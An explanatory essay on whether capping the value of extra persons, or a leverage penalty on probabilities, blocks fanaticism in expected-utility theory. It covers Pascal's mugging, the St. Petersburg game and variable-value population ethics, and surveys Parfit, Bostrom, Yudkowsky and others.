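# Do limits on counting persons stop fanaticism about tiny probabilities?

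## Expected utility, tiny probabilities and two versions of Pascal's mugging

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that for any certain good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, a large enough payoff at that probability is better. Few philosophers defend this view, but it is hard to avoid because it follows from expected utility maximization, a standard account of rational choice, if saving twice as many lives is always twice as good.

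In most of the examples the enormous payoff is a large number of people, so a natural remedy is to limit how much that number can count. One could cap the value that extra people add to an outcome, or lower the probability of being able to affect so many. The usual proposal for lowering the probability is a "leverage penalty", which reduces it in proportion to the number of people affected. If the remedy works and extra people stop counting, can a tiny chance of a huge payoff still determine an agent's choices?

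### Expected utility, fanaticism and bounded utility

An expected utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products and picks the act with the largest sum. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life saved counts as 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10, so the maximizer gives to B, despite the 99% chance that the gift achieves nothing. Many people would accept that choice. But the score stays at 10 if the probability falls by a factor of ten and the number of people rises by a factor of ten. Repeating this step eventually leads to Charity Z, which has one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Charity Z also scores 10, so the maximizer prefers it to saving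 one person for certain.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism precisely. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. V is chosen after ε and v, so it can be as large as needed. Because V is always finite, one cannot avoid fanaticism by doubting that infinite value makes sense. The outcome with value 0 can be a world full of happy people, as long as the differences in value between the three outcomes have the right proportions.

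Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same view "recklessness", and they show that someone who maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit. If there is no limit, then for any sure payoff x and probability p, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so p times the value of y is greater than the value of x. Their definition doesn't specify what the payoff consists of. It may be a number of people helped or good lives created, but it may equally be years of happy life for one person.

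A utility function is bounded if no outcome can go above a finite ceiling or below a finite floor. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 units above the way things are now, and a sure good is worth 1 unit. A long shot with probability p can then contribute at most 1,000 × p units of expected utility, so if p is below one in a thousand, no payoff can make it better than the sure good. Fanaticism is therefore false for this agent. The floor similarly limits how much an unlikely threat can count. Kosonen warns that how much this helps depends on where the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 10³⁰ units, a one in 10²⁹ chance of reaching it has an expected utility of 10, and the agent takes a bet that looks just as fanatical as Charity Z.

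Wilkinson distinguishes value from utility, the quantity whose expectation the agent maximizes. One can hold that the value of happy lives adds up without limit while utility levels off as value grows, or that value itself is bounded. Utility is bounded in both cases. A cap on the contribution of persons is weaker because it limits only one input to value, so value can still grow without bound through other inputs.

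### The St. Petersburg game

The worry is about three centuries old. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, on the third $8, and the prize goes on doubling. The expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. A maximizer of expected money would therefore pay any price to play, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the player has an even chance of winning no more than $2 and three chances in four of winning no more than $4. No formal contradiction follows from this. It looks more like a counterexample to the principle of maximizing expected value.

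Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, answered in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. His answer works for prizes of money but not for prizes in units of utility. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits that version of the game to Paul Weirich, following Karl Menger, and Kosonen uses happy lives as the prize. A bounded utility function does keep the game's expected utility finite. With a ceiling of 1,024 units, each of the first ten possible flips contributes 1 unit, all later flips together contribute 1, and the whole game is worth 11.

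### Yudkowsky's mugger

The modern discussion starts from an October 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The title alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God, but the mugger threatens only a finite number of people.

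The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrows as a notation for very large whole numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high. That number has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, which is around 10⁸⁰. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation.

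But the number takes only a few symbols to define, which causes the problem. Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that sets its starting probabilities by complexity. The best-known scheme of this kind is Ray Solomonoff's. Marcus Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* explains that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to simple environments and low probability to complex ones. Roughly, a hypothesis whose shortest computer program is k bits long starts with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. This formal version of Occam's razor penalizes complexity heavily in everyday cases. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, notes that just 20 bits make a hypothesis a million times less probable.

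That severity is enough against a mugger who offers moderately large numbers. If he offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, one can reply that his story is far more complicated than it sounds, since a full account would have to specify the laws of his home universe and the workings of his mind. If that takes more than 332 bits, the prior probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the expected number of lives saved is less than one. But if he offers a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the same reply would require the story to take something like a googol bits to write down. That is absurd, because the new offer is hardly longer than the old one, so its probability is barely lower even though the payoff is vastly larger.

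Refusing to deal with muggers does not help much either, because every act has some minute probability of affecting 3↑↑↑3 people by some bizarre route, and an agent of this kind has to add up all those possibilities. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the sum does not converge. He constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow as fast as a certain function that no computer program can calculate, and the probabilities do not shrink fast enough to offset this growth. He concludes that, under priors of this type, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

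Persons do not appear in that theorem. If an agent's utility levels off as the number of people grows but rises without limit as a life gets longer, its utility function is unbounded and the sums still diverge.

### Bostrom's mugger

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story for a philosophy journal as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger starts with ordinary promises. Pascal grants that a stranger might be honest one time in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal reasonably refuses, because he thinks larger promises are less likely to be kept and that the man is much less likely to hand over 20,000 livres than 100.

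The mugger then claims magical powers and changes the currency to happy days of life. Pascal's own commitments leave him exposed here. His utility function is unbounded, he deems 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he rejects both risk aversion and any discount for the future. Asked for a probability that the mugger has the powers and will use them to keep whatever promise he makes, Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. An offer of 10 quadrillion days would be exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

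10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ utils − 1 util = 100 − 1 = 99 utils.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics (a surplus of "nearly 100 Utils", the mugger calls it) and gives up the wallet.

This sum includes only one person's welfare, because all 10¹⁸ days (about 2.7 quadrillion years) go to Pascal. The mugger also mentions a great many orphans in the Seventh Dimension who would benefit from the wallet, but only after he has made his final offer, and they contribute nothing to the 99 utils. A cap on the number of persons who count therefore leaves Pascal's surplus at 99 utils. The same cap does change the result for Yudkowsky's threat. Suppose extra deaths stop adding disvalue after the first billion, and the victim thinks there is one chance in 10³⁰ that the threat is genuine. The expected loss is then 10⁻²¹ of a life, and five dollars can do more good than that almost anywhere.

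### The complaint about size

Yudkowsky was not happy with the retelling. In *Pascal's Muggle* he objects that 10¹⁸ is much too small a number for the problem he meant. He would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, and at those odds the offer is worth less than the wallet. About 60 bits of complexity would justify the low figure, and a story about operators from another dimension surely needs more than 60 bits. To outrun a prior that shrinks exponentially, he argues, a payoff must grow by at least double exponentiation. If k bits of description cost a factor of 2ᵏ in probability, a payoff of 2ᵏ only breaks even, whereas a payoff of 2 to the power 2ᵏ wins easily: at k = 10 the probability is 1 in 1,024 and the payoff has more than 300 digits. (Strictly, a payoff of 4ᵏ would outrun the prior too, so this is better read as a rule of thumb than as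 a theorem.)

The complaint seems right as a point about priors. Bostrom's Pascal loses because he names a probability and sticks to it as the offer rises, which he had refused to do when the offer was in livres. With a complexity-based prior, he could have turned down the offer of 10¹⁸ days.

Pascal could not have held out against an offer of 3↑↑↑↑3 days. The size of the number and the number of people are separate features of these stories, so a mugger could combine Yudkowsky's number with Bostrom's single beneficiary. Yudkowsky's original post comes close to this when he remarks that eternal life in Heaven is less intimidating than the thought of spending 3↑↑↑↑3 years there. The value of promising one person that many happy years grows fast enough to defeat a complexity-based prior.

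Many of the examples involve crowds, partly for convenience. Wilkinson's main case is a choice between saving one life for certain and funding research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He says he chose many lives because some readers think a single life can add only a bounded amount to the value of the world. He considers that dispute irrelevant to his argument, but it is central for anyone who hopes to stop fanaticism by limiting persons. His remarks on averageism, the theory that ranks populations by average welfare, suggest why. Under averageism, adding people at the existing average changes nothing, which is about as strict as a limit on numbers can be. Yet in a population of eight billion, one life that gains more than eight billion units of welfare raises the average by more than one unit, and a long enough life raises it past any finite figure, so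 averageism combined with expected value theory is also fanatical.

Whether a limit on persons is enough therefore depends on what else the value of an outcome can depend on. The candidates are these:

- The number of persons, which is the quantity that the remedy restrains.
- Welfare intensity, or how good or bad a life is per unit of time.
- Duration. Bostrom's mugger trades in this one.
- Ranked or infinite goods. Some hold that one good is lexically superior to another, meaning that any amount of the first outweighs every amount of the second, and others that a single outcome can have infinite value.
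- Impersonal goods, such as beauty or the survival of a species, if these have value that is not part of any individual's welfare.
- Effects through correlated decisions. In a very large world there may be a great many agents who reason alike, with no causal link between them, and on some theories of choice a person deciding what to do should take account of what all of them will do.

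## Limiting how much the number of persons can add to value

Philosophers proposed limits on how much the number of persons can add to value more than twenty years before Yudkowsky introduced his mugger, because they were worried about how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, with zero marking a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A billion people at level 100 then have a total of 100 billion, so 101 billion people at level 1 would be better, even though each of their lives is barely worth living. In general, for any happy population, however large and happy, some larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion.

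A cap on how much the number of people can add to value would block both this problem and fanaticism, which have the same structure. In fanaticism, a large enough number of people makes up for a minute probability, while in this problem it makes up for a minute amount of welfare in each life.

### Why further lives might matter less

The case for a cap starts from the judgement that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even leaving aside the effects on those already alive. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, thought many people share this judgement. He offered an analogy with animals, which Sider (1991) retells in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*. We go to great trouble to save the last members of an endangered species simply because so few are left. If the same is true of people, adding people improves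 a nearly empty world, but a crowded world improves mainly when the people in it live better.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described several such views. He found one of them more plausible than a flat limit. On this view, each extra life adds some value, but the amount shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows, and the total has a ceiling that rises with the quality of life. He expected most people who hold this view to agree that the world, with several billion people, has in effect already reached the ceiling.

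Parfit pointed out that diminishing value is not enough to produce a ceiling. If successive lives add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit. It grows slowly, since about 10⁴³ lives are needed to reach 100, but a mugger can claim that 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, which is far more. If successive lives instead add 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total never reaches 2.

Parfit's "Limited Quantity View" sets its limit on the happiness in "any period", so a mugger could get around it by spreading his 3↑↑↑↑3 people over a very long future, in which each century has its own limit. Only a limit that covers everyone who ever lives prevents this.

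### A formula with a ceiling

The simplest capped theories multiply average welfare by a function of population size:

V = g(n) × average welfare

Here n is the number of people who ever live, and g never falls as n rises. V is total welfare if g(n) = n and average welfare if g(n) is always 1. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) traces the general idea to Hurka and this fully specified form to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who called it number-dampened. This form avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if g is bounded.

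For example, let each life count for 0.999 times as much as the one before:

g(n) = 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.999ⁿ) / 0.001

This gives about 632 at n = 1,000 and about 999.95 at n = 10,000, and it never reaches 1,000. A thousand people at level 100 have a value of about 63,200. People at level 1 have a total value below 1,000 however many of them there are, so the large, drab population never has more value than the thousand people at level 100.

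Suppose that 10,000 people exist and a mugger offers to create 3↑↑↑↑3 more at the same average level. Because g(10,000) is at most 0.046 below the ceiling, the offer would be worth less than 0.046 times average welfare even if he were certain to deliver. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10³⁰, the offer is worth less than 5 × 10⁻³² times average welfare. Improving one existing person's life by 1% of the average is worth 0.001 times average welfare, which is more than 10²⁸ times as much.

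The cap also works when the new lives are not average. A crowd twice as well off as the present population would roughly double V, and a miserable crowd would pull V down to about 1,000 times its own level of misery. Both changes are finite, and no increase in the crowd's size makes them much bigger. (A mugger could still offer better lives instead of more of them, since nothing in the formula limits the average.)

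With this g, the terms remaining after any number of lives add up to 1,000 times the next term. Unlimited further average lives are therefore worth 1,000 times as much as one more average life, whether 10 people already exist or 10 billion. The agent will give up one sure extra life for a chance of a vast number of lives if that chance is better than one in 1,000, but not otherwise. A ratio between successive terms closer to 1 raises the ceiling on value and makes the agent accept longer odds.

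### Ng's dilemma and the two ranked views

A cap that avoids the repugnant conclusion must violate at least one of two attractive principles, because *What should we do about future generations?* (Ng 1989) shows that together they imply that conclusion. Under Mere Addition, adding lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off, does not make an outcome worse. Under Non-Antiegalitarianism, a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

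By Mere Addition, adding 999,000 people at level 1 to a population of 1,000 people at level 100 makes it no worse. The average level is then 1.099, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism a population of a million people all at level 1.1 is better. The two principles therefore imply that a million lives barely worth living are better than a thousand excellent ones, and the same steps work from any starting point.

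Ng worked out the dampened alternative himself, but he kept both principles, accepted the repugnant conclusion, and recommended total welfare for impartial comparisons. Parfit (2016) reports that several others have reluctantly accepted the conclusion, and that some of them blame its apparent repugnance on our inability to imagine very large numbers. Anyone who accepts the conclusion loses one of the main reasons for wanting a cap, though the muggings are still a reason to want one.

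Anyone who wants a cap has to give up one of the two principles. Sider's "geometrism" violates the one about equality. It lists people whose lives are worth living from best off to worst off, counts the first life in full, and divides the value of each later one by a further factor of r, a number slightly above 1. Lives not worth living go on a separate list, ordered from worst off to best off. If r is 1/0.999 and everyone is equally well off, this gives the formula above. Adding a life worth living always raises the total, so Mere Addition holds.

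But the theory gives the best-off people the most weight. With r exaggerated to 2, two people at level 10 have a value of 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 16 and one at 2 have a value of 16 + 1 = 17, even though the second pair has less total welfare and is much less equal. Sider did not recommend the theory, which he constructed to refute a claim that no compromise between total and average welfare could satisfy Mere Addition.

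Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, give up Mere Addition instead, and they do recommend their theory. Rank discounting lists people from worst off to best off and gives each successive person a smaller weight:

V = β(u₁ − c) + β²(u₂ − c) + β³(u₃ − c) + …

In this sum, u₁ is the utility of the worst-off person, u₂ that of the next, and so on. Utility is an increasing function of lifetime welfare. β lies between 0 and 1, and c is the utility of a reference life that is neutral or somewhat better. The weights depend only on rank, not on a person's identity or date of birth. As β approaches 1, the ranking approaches a plain sum of u − c, and as β approaches 0, the utilities of the worst-off people determine the ranking.

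Asheim and Zuber had climate policy in mind. Suppose a sacrifice by the present generation would give every later generation the same small benefit. A plain sum requires the sacrifice whenever there are enough later generations, while a rule based only on the worst off never requires it. Rank discounting allows a trade-off between the present and the future because its weights add up to a finite total.

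It works against the mugger much as the simple formula does. Suppose β = 0.999 and c = 0. If the promised people are better off than the existing 10,000, they occupy the highest ranks, and their weights sum to about 0.045. If they are worse off, they take the low ranks and push everyone else up to ranks with very little weight, so the value moves towards that of a world where everyone lives as they do. Mere Addition fails because adding worse-off people pushes others up the ranks in this way. With β = ½, one person at level 10 has a value of 5, but adding somebody at level 1 reduces it to 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.

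### Removing the headcount altogether

Averaging is the limiting case, where the number of people doesn't matter at all, and this looks wrong in small worlds. Sider uses a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve, both at level 100, could create a hundred people at level 99 without making themselves worse off. The average would drop to about 99, so averaging implies that creating these people would be wrong. Averaging also gives strange results in bad worlds, where adding a person at −5 to a population at −10 counts as an improvement. A capped g avoids the verdict about Adam and Eve because it stays close to n while the population is small.

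Others would count only the people who will exist whatever the agent chooses, so people the mugger would create add nothing to the value of his offer. This view, often called person-affecting, has a humane motive. Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, complains that even on theories of diminishing value, creating happy people can sometimes outweigh relieving existing misery. He says that creating happy people is no way to deal with the misery of those who already exist.

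The main objection to this view is the non-identity problem. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now or wait and have a different child, who would get a better start in life. Each child's existence depends on her choice, so a view that counts only people who will exist whatever she does gives her no reason to wait. Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, makes the same point about policies that use up resources, because the people who later live with the consequences would never have been born under a different policy. One could answer that being brought into existence benefits a person, and benefits a happier person more. But Parfit shows that adding up these benefits leads back to the repugnant conclusion, with the number of people again adding to value.

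The person-affecting view also protects against only some muggers. A mugger might say that 3↑↑↑↑3 people already live in his home universe and that he will kill them unless his victim pays. Those people would exist whatever the victim chose, so the view counts each of them in full and places no limit on their total. A bounded g does limit the total, because killing everyone can remove no more than the welfare that was in the average.

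### Distant populations

James Hudson, in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987), argued that compromise theories are no improvement on average or total utilitarianism. Sider presents one of Hudson's arguments by asking whether it would be right to create a hermit who would have a life worth living and never meet anybody. Creating him would be wrong if very many ancient Egyptians lived splendidly, because he would lower the average, and right if very many lived wretchedly, because he would raise it. It seems absurd that the answer should depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived.

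Hurka's theory has a weaker form of this consequence too, and Sider reports that Hurka found it acceptable. Geometrism avoids the problem with a single hermit, whose life always adds some value, but Sider concedes that it fails with two. With r = 2 again, if nobody else ever lives, creating hermits at levels 10 and 4 gives a value of 12, and creating them at levels 9 and 7 gives 12.5, so the second pair is better. If there were also three Egyptians at level 6, the values would be 15.5 and 15.125, and the first pair would be better.

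A defender can reply that a cap is meant to have this dependence, since if further lives matter less once many people exist, it must matter how many exist. This reply answers the complaint about the Egyptians' number better than the complaint about their happiness. The dependence also means that a cap's practical implications rest on facts nobody knows. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that with enough people in the background, such theories come to agree with theories that simply add up the value of lives.

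Giving up Mere Addition has a worse consequence, the sadistic conclusion, which says that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The formula gives 10,000 people at level 100 a value of about 99,995. Adding one person at −10 lowers it to about 99,984, while adding 10,000 people at level 1 lowers it to 50,500. Bossert and colleagues prove that every theory in a broad class, which includes number-dampened views and rank discounting, implies either the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic one if small inequalities stop mattering as populations grow. Geometrism does not meet this condition, and it avoids both conclusions.

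Asheim and Zuber can reply that rank discounting avoids the worse version, on which every population of terrible lives, taken by itself, is better than some population of good lives. Adding a life not worth living is also never an improvement under rank discounting, though it sometimes is under averaging.

### Late lives and the height of the ceiling

If each life adds 0.999 times as much value as the one before, the 20,000th adds about two billionths as much as the first. This discount applies only to the value of bringing another person into existence, so it is less callous towards later people than it looks. Once a person exists, her welfare enters the average on the same terms as everyone else's, and relieving her pain is worth as much as relieving the same pain in the first person who ever lived.

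The ratio 0.999 is in any case far too low for a world that has already held more than 100 billion people, and Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, ask how high a plausible one would have to be. They imagine a happy professor in a rich country today, and a long, splendid future in which most people live much better than she does. Surely her existence does not make the history of the world worse. Their example has 120 billion past people at level 1, a billion excellent present lives at level 2 and a trillion future people at level 10. They use the function

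f(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α)

in which α does the job that 1,000 did above. Adding one more life at level 2 lowers the average, so it avoids making things worse only if numbers still count for a good deal after 1.1 trillion people. That requires an α of at least 2.35 trillion. The same test for rank discounting requires a β of at least 0.999999999999777.

With settings like these, the theories behave very much like a plain sum. To outweigh 10 billion very well-off people, a population with 1% as much welfare per person would need a trillion people on the total view, 1.13 trillion under rank discounting and 1.30 trillion under the number-dampened formula. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that anyone who finds the total view repugnant should find these theories repugnant too. They allow one way to avoid this conclusion, which is to limit how much a single person's welfare can contribute, so that the splendid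 future no longer makes the professor look like a burden. Some enormous gains to people who are already very well off would then have no moral value.

The calibration argument weakens the cap less as an answer to Yudkowsky's mugging than as an answer to the repugnant conclusion. With α at 2.35 trillion, an unlimited number of further average lives is worth 2.35 trillion times as much as one. An agent would therefore give up one certain extra life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of unlimited lives, which many people will find reckless, but would refuse if the chance were one in 10³⁰.

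### Capping the badness of suffering

All these formulas limit the disvalue of bad lives as well as the value of good ones. Under the first formula, a world with a million people in torment is hardly better than one with a billion. Many people accept such a limit for happy lives but reject it for tortured ones.

The obvious fix is to cap only the value of good lives and count every bad life in full. Suppose, though, that one person in a million suffers terribly and everyone else flourishes. As the population grows in these proportions, the value of the flourishing lives levels off while the disvalue of the suffering keeps rising, so a big enough world is worse than nothing, even though almost everyone in it is happy. The fix also fails to stop Yudkowsky's mugger. If he threatens to create and torture 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a cap on good lives alone does not reduce the expected loss.

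## Lowering the probability of affecting many persons

Anyone who adopts a full population cap has to accept that a torturer's second billion victims hardly matter. A leverage penalty avoids this because it changes only an agent's beliefs. She can still count every victim and every happy life in full, but the more people a stranger tells her she can save, the less likely she thinks it is that she can save them.

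That may look like a belief chosen for its convenience. One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* objected that we may revise our utilities when they lead to bad choices, because they express our preferences, but that probabilities should only match the world. A defender of the penalty therefore needs a reason for it other than that it blocks Pascal's mugging.

### Hanson's counting argument

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to assign a low probability to affecting many persons, and Yudkowsky developed it in *Pascal's Muggle*. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fates of a great many others, because there are only so many people whose fates can be decided.

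Yudkowsky makes this precise with two deliberately loose stipulations. Someone is solely responsible for an event if the causal chain leading to it runs through at most ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. A decision settles a person's fate only if it is so important that her life could contain at most ten like it. Therefore, at most 10 × 10 = 100 people can be responsible for any one person's fate.

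Now suppose that M people ever exist. There are at most 100M pairs made up of a person and somebody responsible for her fate. Anyone responsible for the fates of N people takes up N of those pairs, so at most 100M/N people can hold such a position. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most

(100M / N) ÷ M = 100 / N

In a world of a million people, for example, at most 100 could each decide the fates of all million, which is one person in 10,000. M drops out of the result, so it makes no difference how large the universe is. If an agent starts by treating herself as a random draw from everyone who exists, the number of people she can expect to save is at most

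(100 / N) × N = 100

whether the mugger says a thousand or 3↑↑↑↑3. He can no longer improve his offer by naming a bigger number.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't imply this. A commenter on the post thought it might, since the probabilities of all possible population sizes have to add up to 1, while 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. The probability that exactly n people exist therefore can't stay above 1/n for every large n. Another commenter pointed out that this still allows exceptions, and that under a complexity-based prior the exceptions include the numbers a mugger would name. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, so such a prior gives that number far more probability than almost any other of similar size.

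### The Muggle

The Muggle in Yudkowsky's title, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels, illustrates an awkward consequence of the penalty. In his dialogue, a shabby mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The woman he stops thinks her chance of being able to affect so many people is about one in a googolplex, so she refuses. The sky then splits open, and the mugger's image appears in the gap, seated at a keyboard. People in the street scream, so they evidently see it too, but she still refuses.

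Her reasoning is sound, given the prior. She would need something like a googol bits of evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, and her eyes send her brain only about a megabit per second after early processing. The chance that all her neurons randomly rearranged themselves to fake the scene is also greater than one in a googolplex, so nothing the mugger could show her would be enough.

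A few days later, at the physics institute where she works, a colleague shows her some simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. She calculates that, if they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, who will never exist if present-day humanity destroys itself. People alive now would then have more influence than she thinks possible, so she rejects the equations. This seems a more serious problem than the one in the alley, because the penalty now leads her to reject good physics.

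Futures the size of the observable universe don't cause this trouble. For the sake of argument, *Pascal's Muggle* supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking round a room provides enough evidence if only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries contain experiences like those of an ordinary human doing so. The penalty therefore allows a person to believe that humanity has an exceptional place in history, as long as her experiences are at least as rare as the influence she thinks she has.

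A claim about a googolplex people fails that requirement because, in a population that large, far more people would hallucinate the scene in the alley than could really save everyone else.

### Paying a man you think is lying

Yudkowsky noticed later that the penalty does let evidence change what the agent does, even though it hardly changes what she believes. Suppose the promise is 3↑↑↑3 lives and she starts with a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. When the sky opens, she sees something that she would have given less than one chance in a billion that morning, and that is just what she should expect if the mugger has the powers he claims. Her evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least a billion, meaning that it is at least a billion times more probable if his story is true than if it is false. The expected number of lives saved is now at least

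(10⁹ / 3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10⁹

and she hands over the five dollars. She would do the same if he had said 3↑↑↑4, since the number cancels again. Only the strength of the evidence matters.

She behaves much better than the Muggle, but her state of mind is strange, because she pays while virtually certain that the man is lying. In *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky admits to finding the reasoning suspicious and "overly clever", and says he would respond differently. A person who has assigned something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and then sees ten-billion-to-one evidence for it, should suspect that the original figure was a mistake rather than calmly move to 10⁻⁹⁰, because someone with well-calibrated probabilities would almost never find herself in that situation.

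The mugger in his dialogue tries to exploit this. Even a century of sensory data could not have a likelihood ratio above about 10 to the power 10²⁶. So if a hole in the sky would make Yudkowsky take the claim seriously, he must already give it a probability of at least one in 10 to the power 10²⁶. That is minute, but it is so much larger than 1/3↑↑↑3 that the expected benefit is still enormous, so the mugger says he should pay now. Yudkowsky refuses, and accepts that this makes him logically incoherent. He argues that a reasoner with limited computing power can't check all her probabilities in advance, so she may revise them when the evidence arrives, but not when she is only asked to imagine it. This plausibly describes how sensible people behave, but it is incomplete as a rule for choosing, and he concedes that he has left it somewhat underspecified.

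### Why complexity has to come back

An upper limit of 100 expected lives is not low, since even one expected life is a bargain at five dollars. Yudkowsky has a mugger point this out to a victim who assigns a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to his offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for that price. She asks whether he would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny instead, and he agrees. The smaller number has a probability 500 times higher, so she still expects to save one life, and she pays the penny.

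There is also a problem with the total. A 1/n chance of saving n lives contributes one expected life for every n, so adding up the possibilities gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St. Petersburg game. Yudkowsky's solution is to apply both penalties at once. If it takes k bits to describe the mugger's story, the expected number of lives becomes roughly

2⁻ᵏ × (1 / N) × N = 2⁻ᵏ

which is less than a billionth of a life at k = 30. The contributions of more and more complicated stories shrink quickly, and he expects the whole sum to converge.

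The second penalty also changes what the victim should do in the alley. With only the leverage penalty, billion-to-one evidence gives a billion expected lives. If the mugger's story also takes 60 bits to describe, the figure is 10⁹ × 2⁻⁶⁰, or about a billionth of a life, and she should keep her money until she sees stronger evidence. (A hole in the sky may well be far stronger evidence than a billion to one.) How much evidence she needs depends on how complicated the story is, but still not on how many people are in it.

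Yudkowsky also asked what reality would have to be like for these probabilities to be correct. His best candidate is a multiverse in which every computable universe exists. Each universe has a share of reality that halves with every extra bit in its program, and that share is divided among all the things in the universe that can cause anything. Some commenters saw no reason why an untestable multiverse should affect how to make decisions. He answered that he was not endorsing the multiverse, and that he used it mainly to show that the two penalties are consistent with each other.

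That claim is modest, as is the rest of the post. Yudkowsky first described the problem as "semi-open", but changed this to "wide-open" after a reader objected that even a correct solution would need arguments strong enough to justify building it into an AI. Hanson commented that Yudkowsky had understood his suggestion, and that he expected people to come up with more scenarios to upset it.

### Could one do without the penalty?

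In December 2017 two writers on LessWrong tried to reject the mugger by other means. Alex Mennen attacked the assumption that made the penalty seem necessary, which he called the linear utility hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the value of someone's having a given experience does not depend on what else exists. Mennen gave a counterexample with ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ flourishing lives are assured, and you can gamble them for a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² lives and a 90% chance of nothing. On the linear view the gamble is ten times better, since 0.1 × 10¹⁰² = 10¹⁰¹. Mennen could not accept that he ought to take it, and he concluded that utility is bounded.

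One commenter said he would tentatively take the gamble. He suspected that people who refuse are comparing the exponents, 100 and 102, which look almost equal. That explanation seems inadequate, since many people would also refuse to bet the existing world on a 10% chance of a hundred more like it, where the numbers are easy to grasp. But their refusal shows at most that value levels off as lives are added, and it would take a further argument to show that there is a bound on everything that matters.

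Mennen also attacked the penalty directly, with a hypothesis on which 3↑↑↑3 copies of you exist. His follow-up post, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, reports the objection that there is a much more likely alternative, in which the copies exist but there are no powerful muggers, only the usual proportion of impostors. If the copies all decide alike, a policy of paying costs five dollars an enormous number of times in that world. The huge number then multiplies the costs of paying as well as the benefits, so it no longer determines whether you should pay.

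Zvi Mowshowitz replied to both Yudkowsky and Mennen two days after Mennen's first post. He would refuse to pay before the sky opens and pay afterwards, and he justifies both choices without using probabilities near one in a googolplex. He argues that muggers carry guns because people hand their wallets to men with guns, and that they would carry bananas if people paid men with bananas. Likewise, anyone who pays because a mugger names a large number gives liars a reason to name large numbers. This worry disappears once the mugger has torn open the sky, because the display must have cost him more than five dollars.

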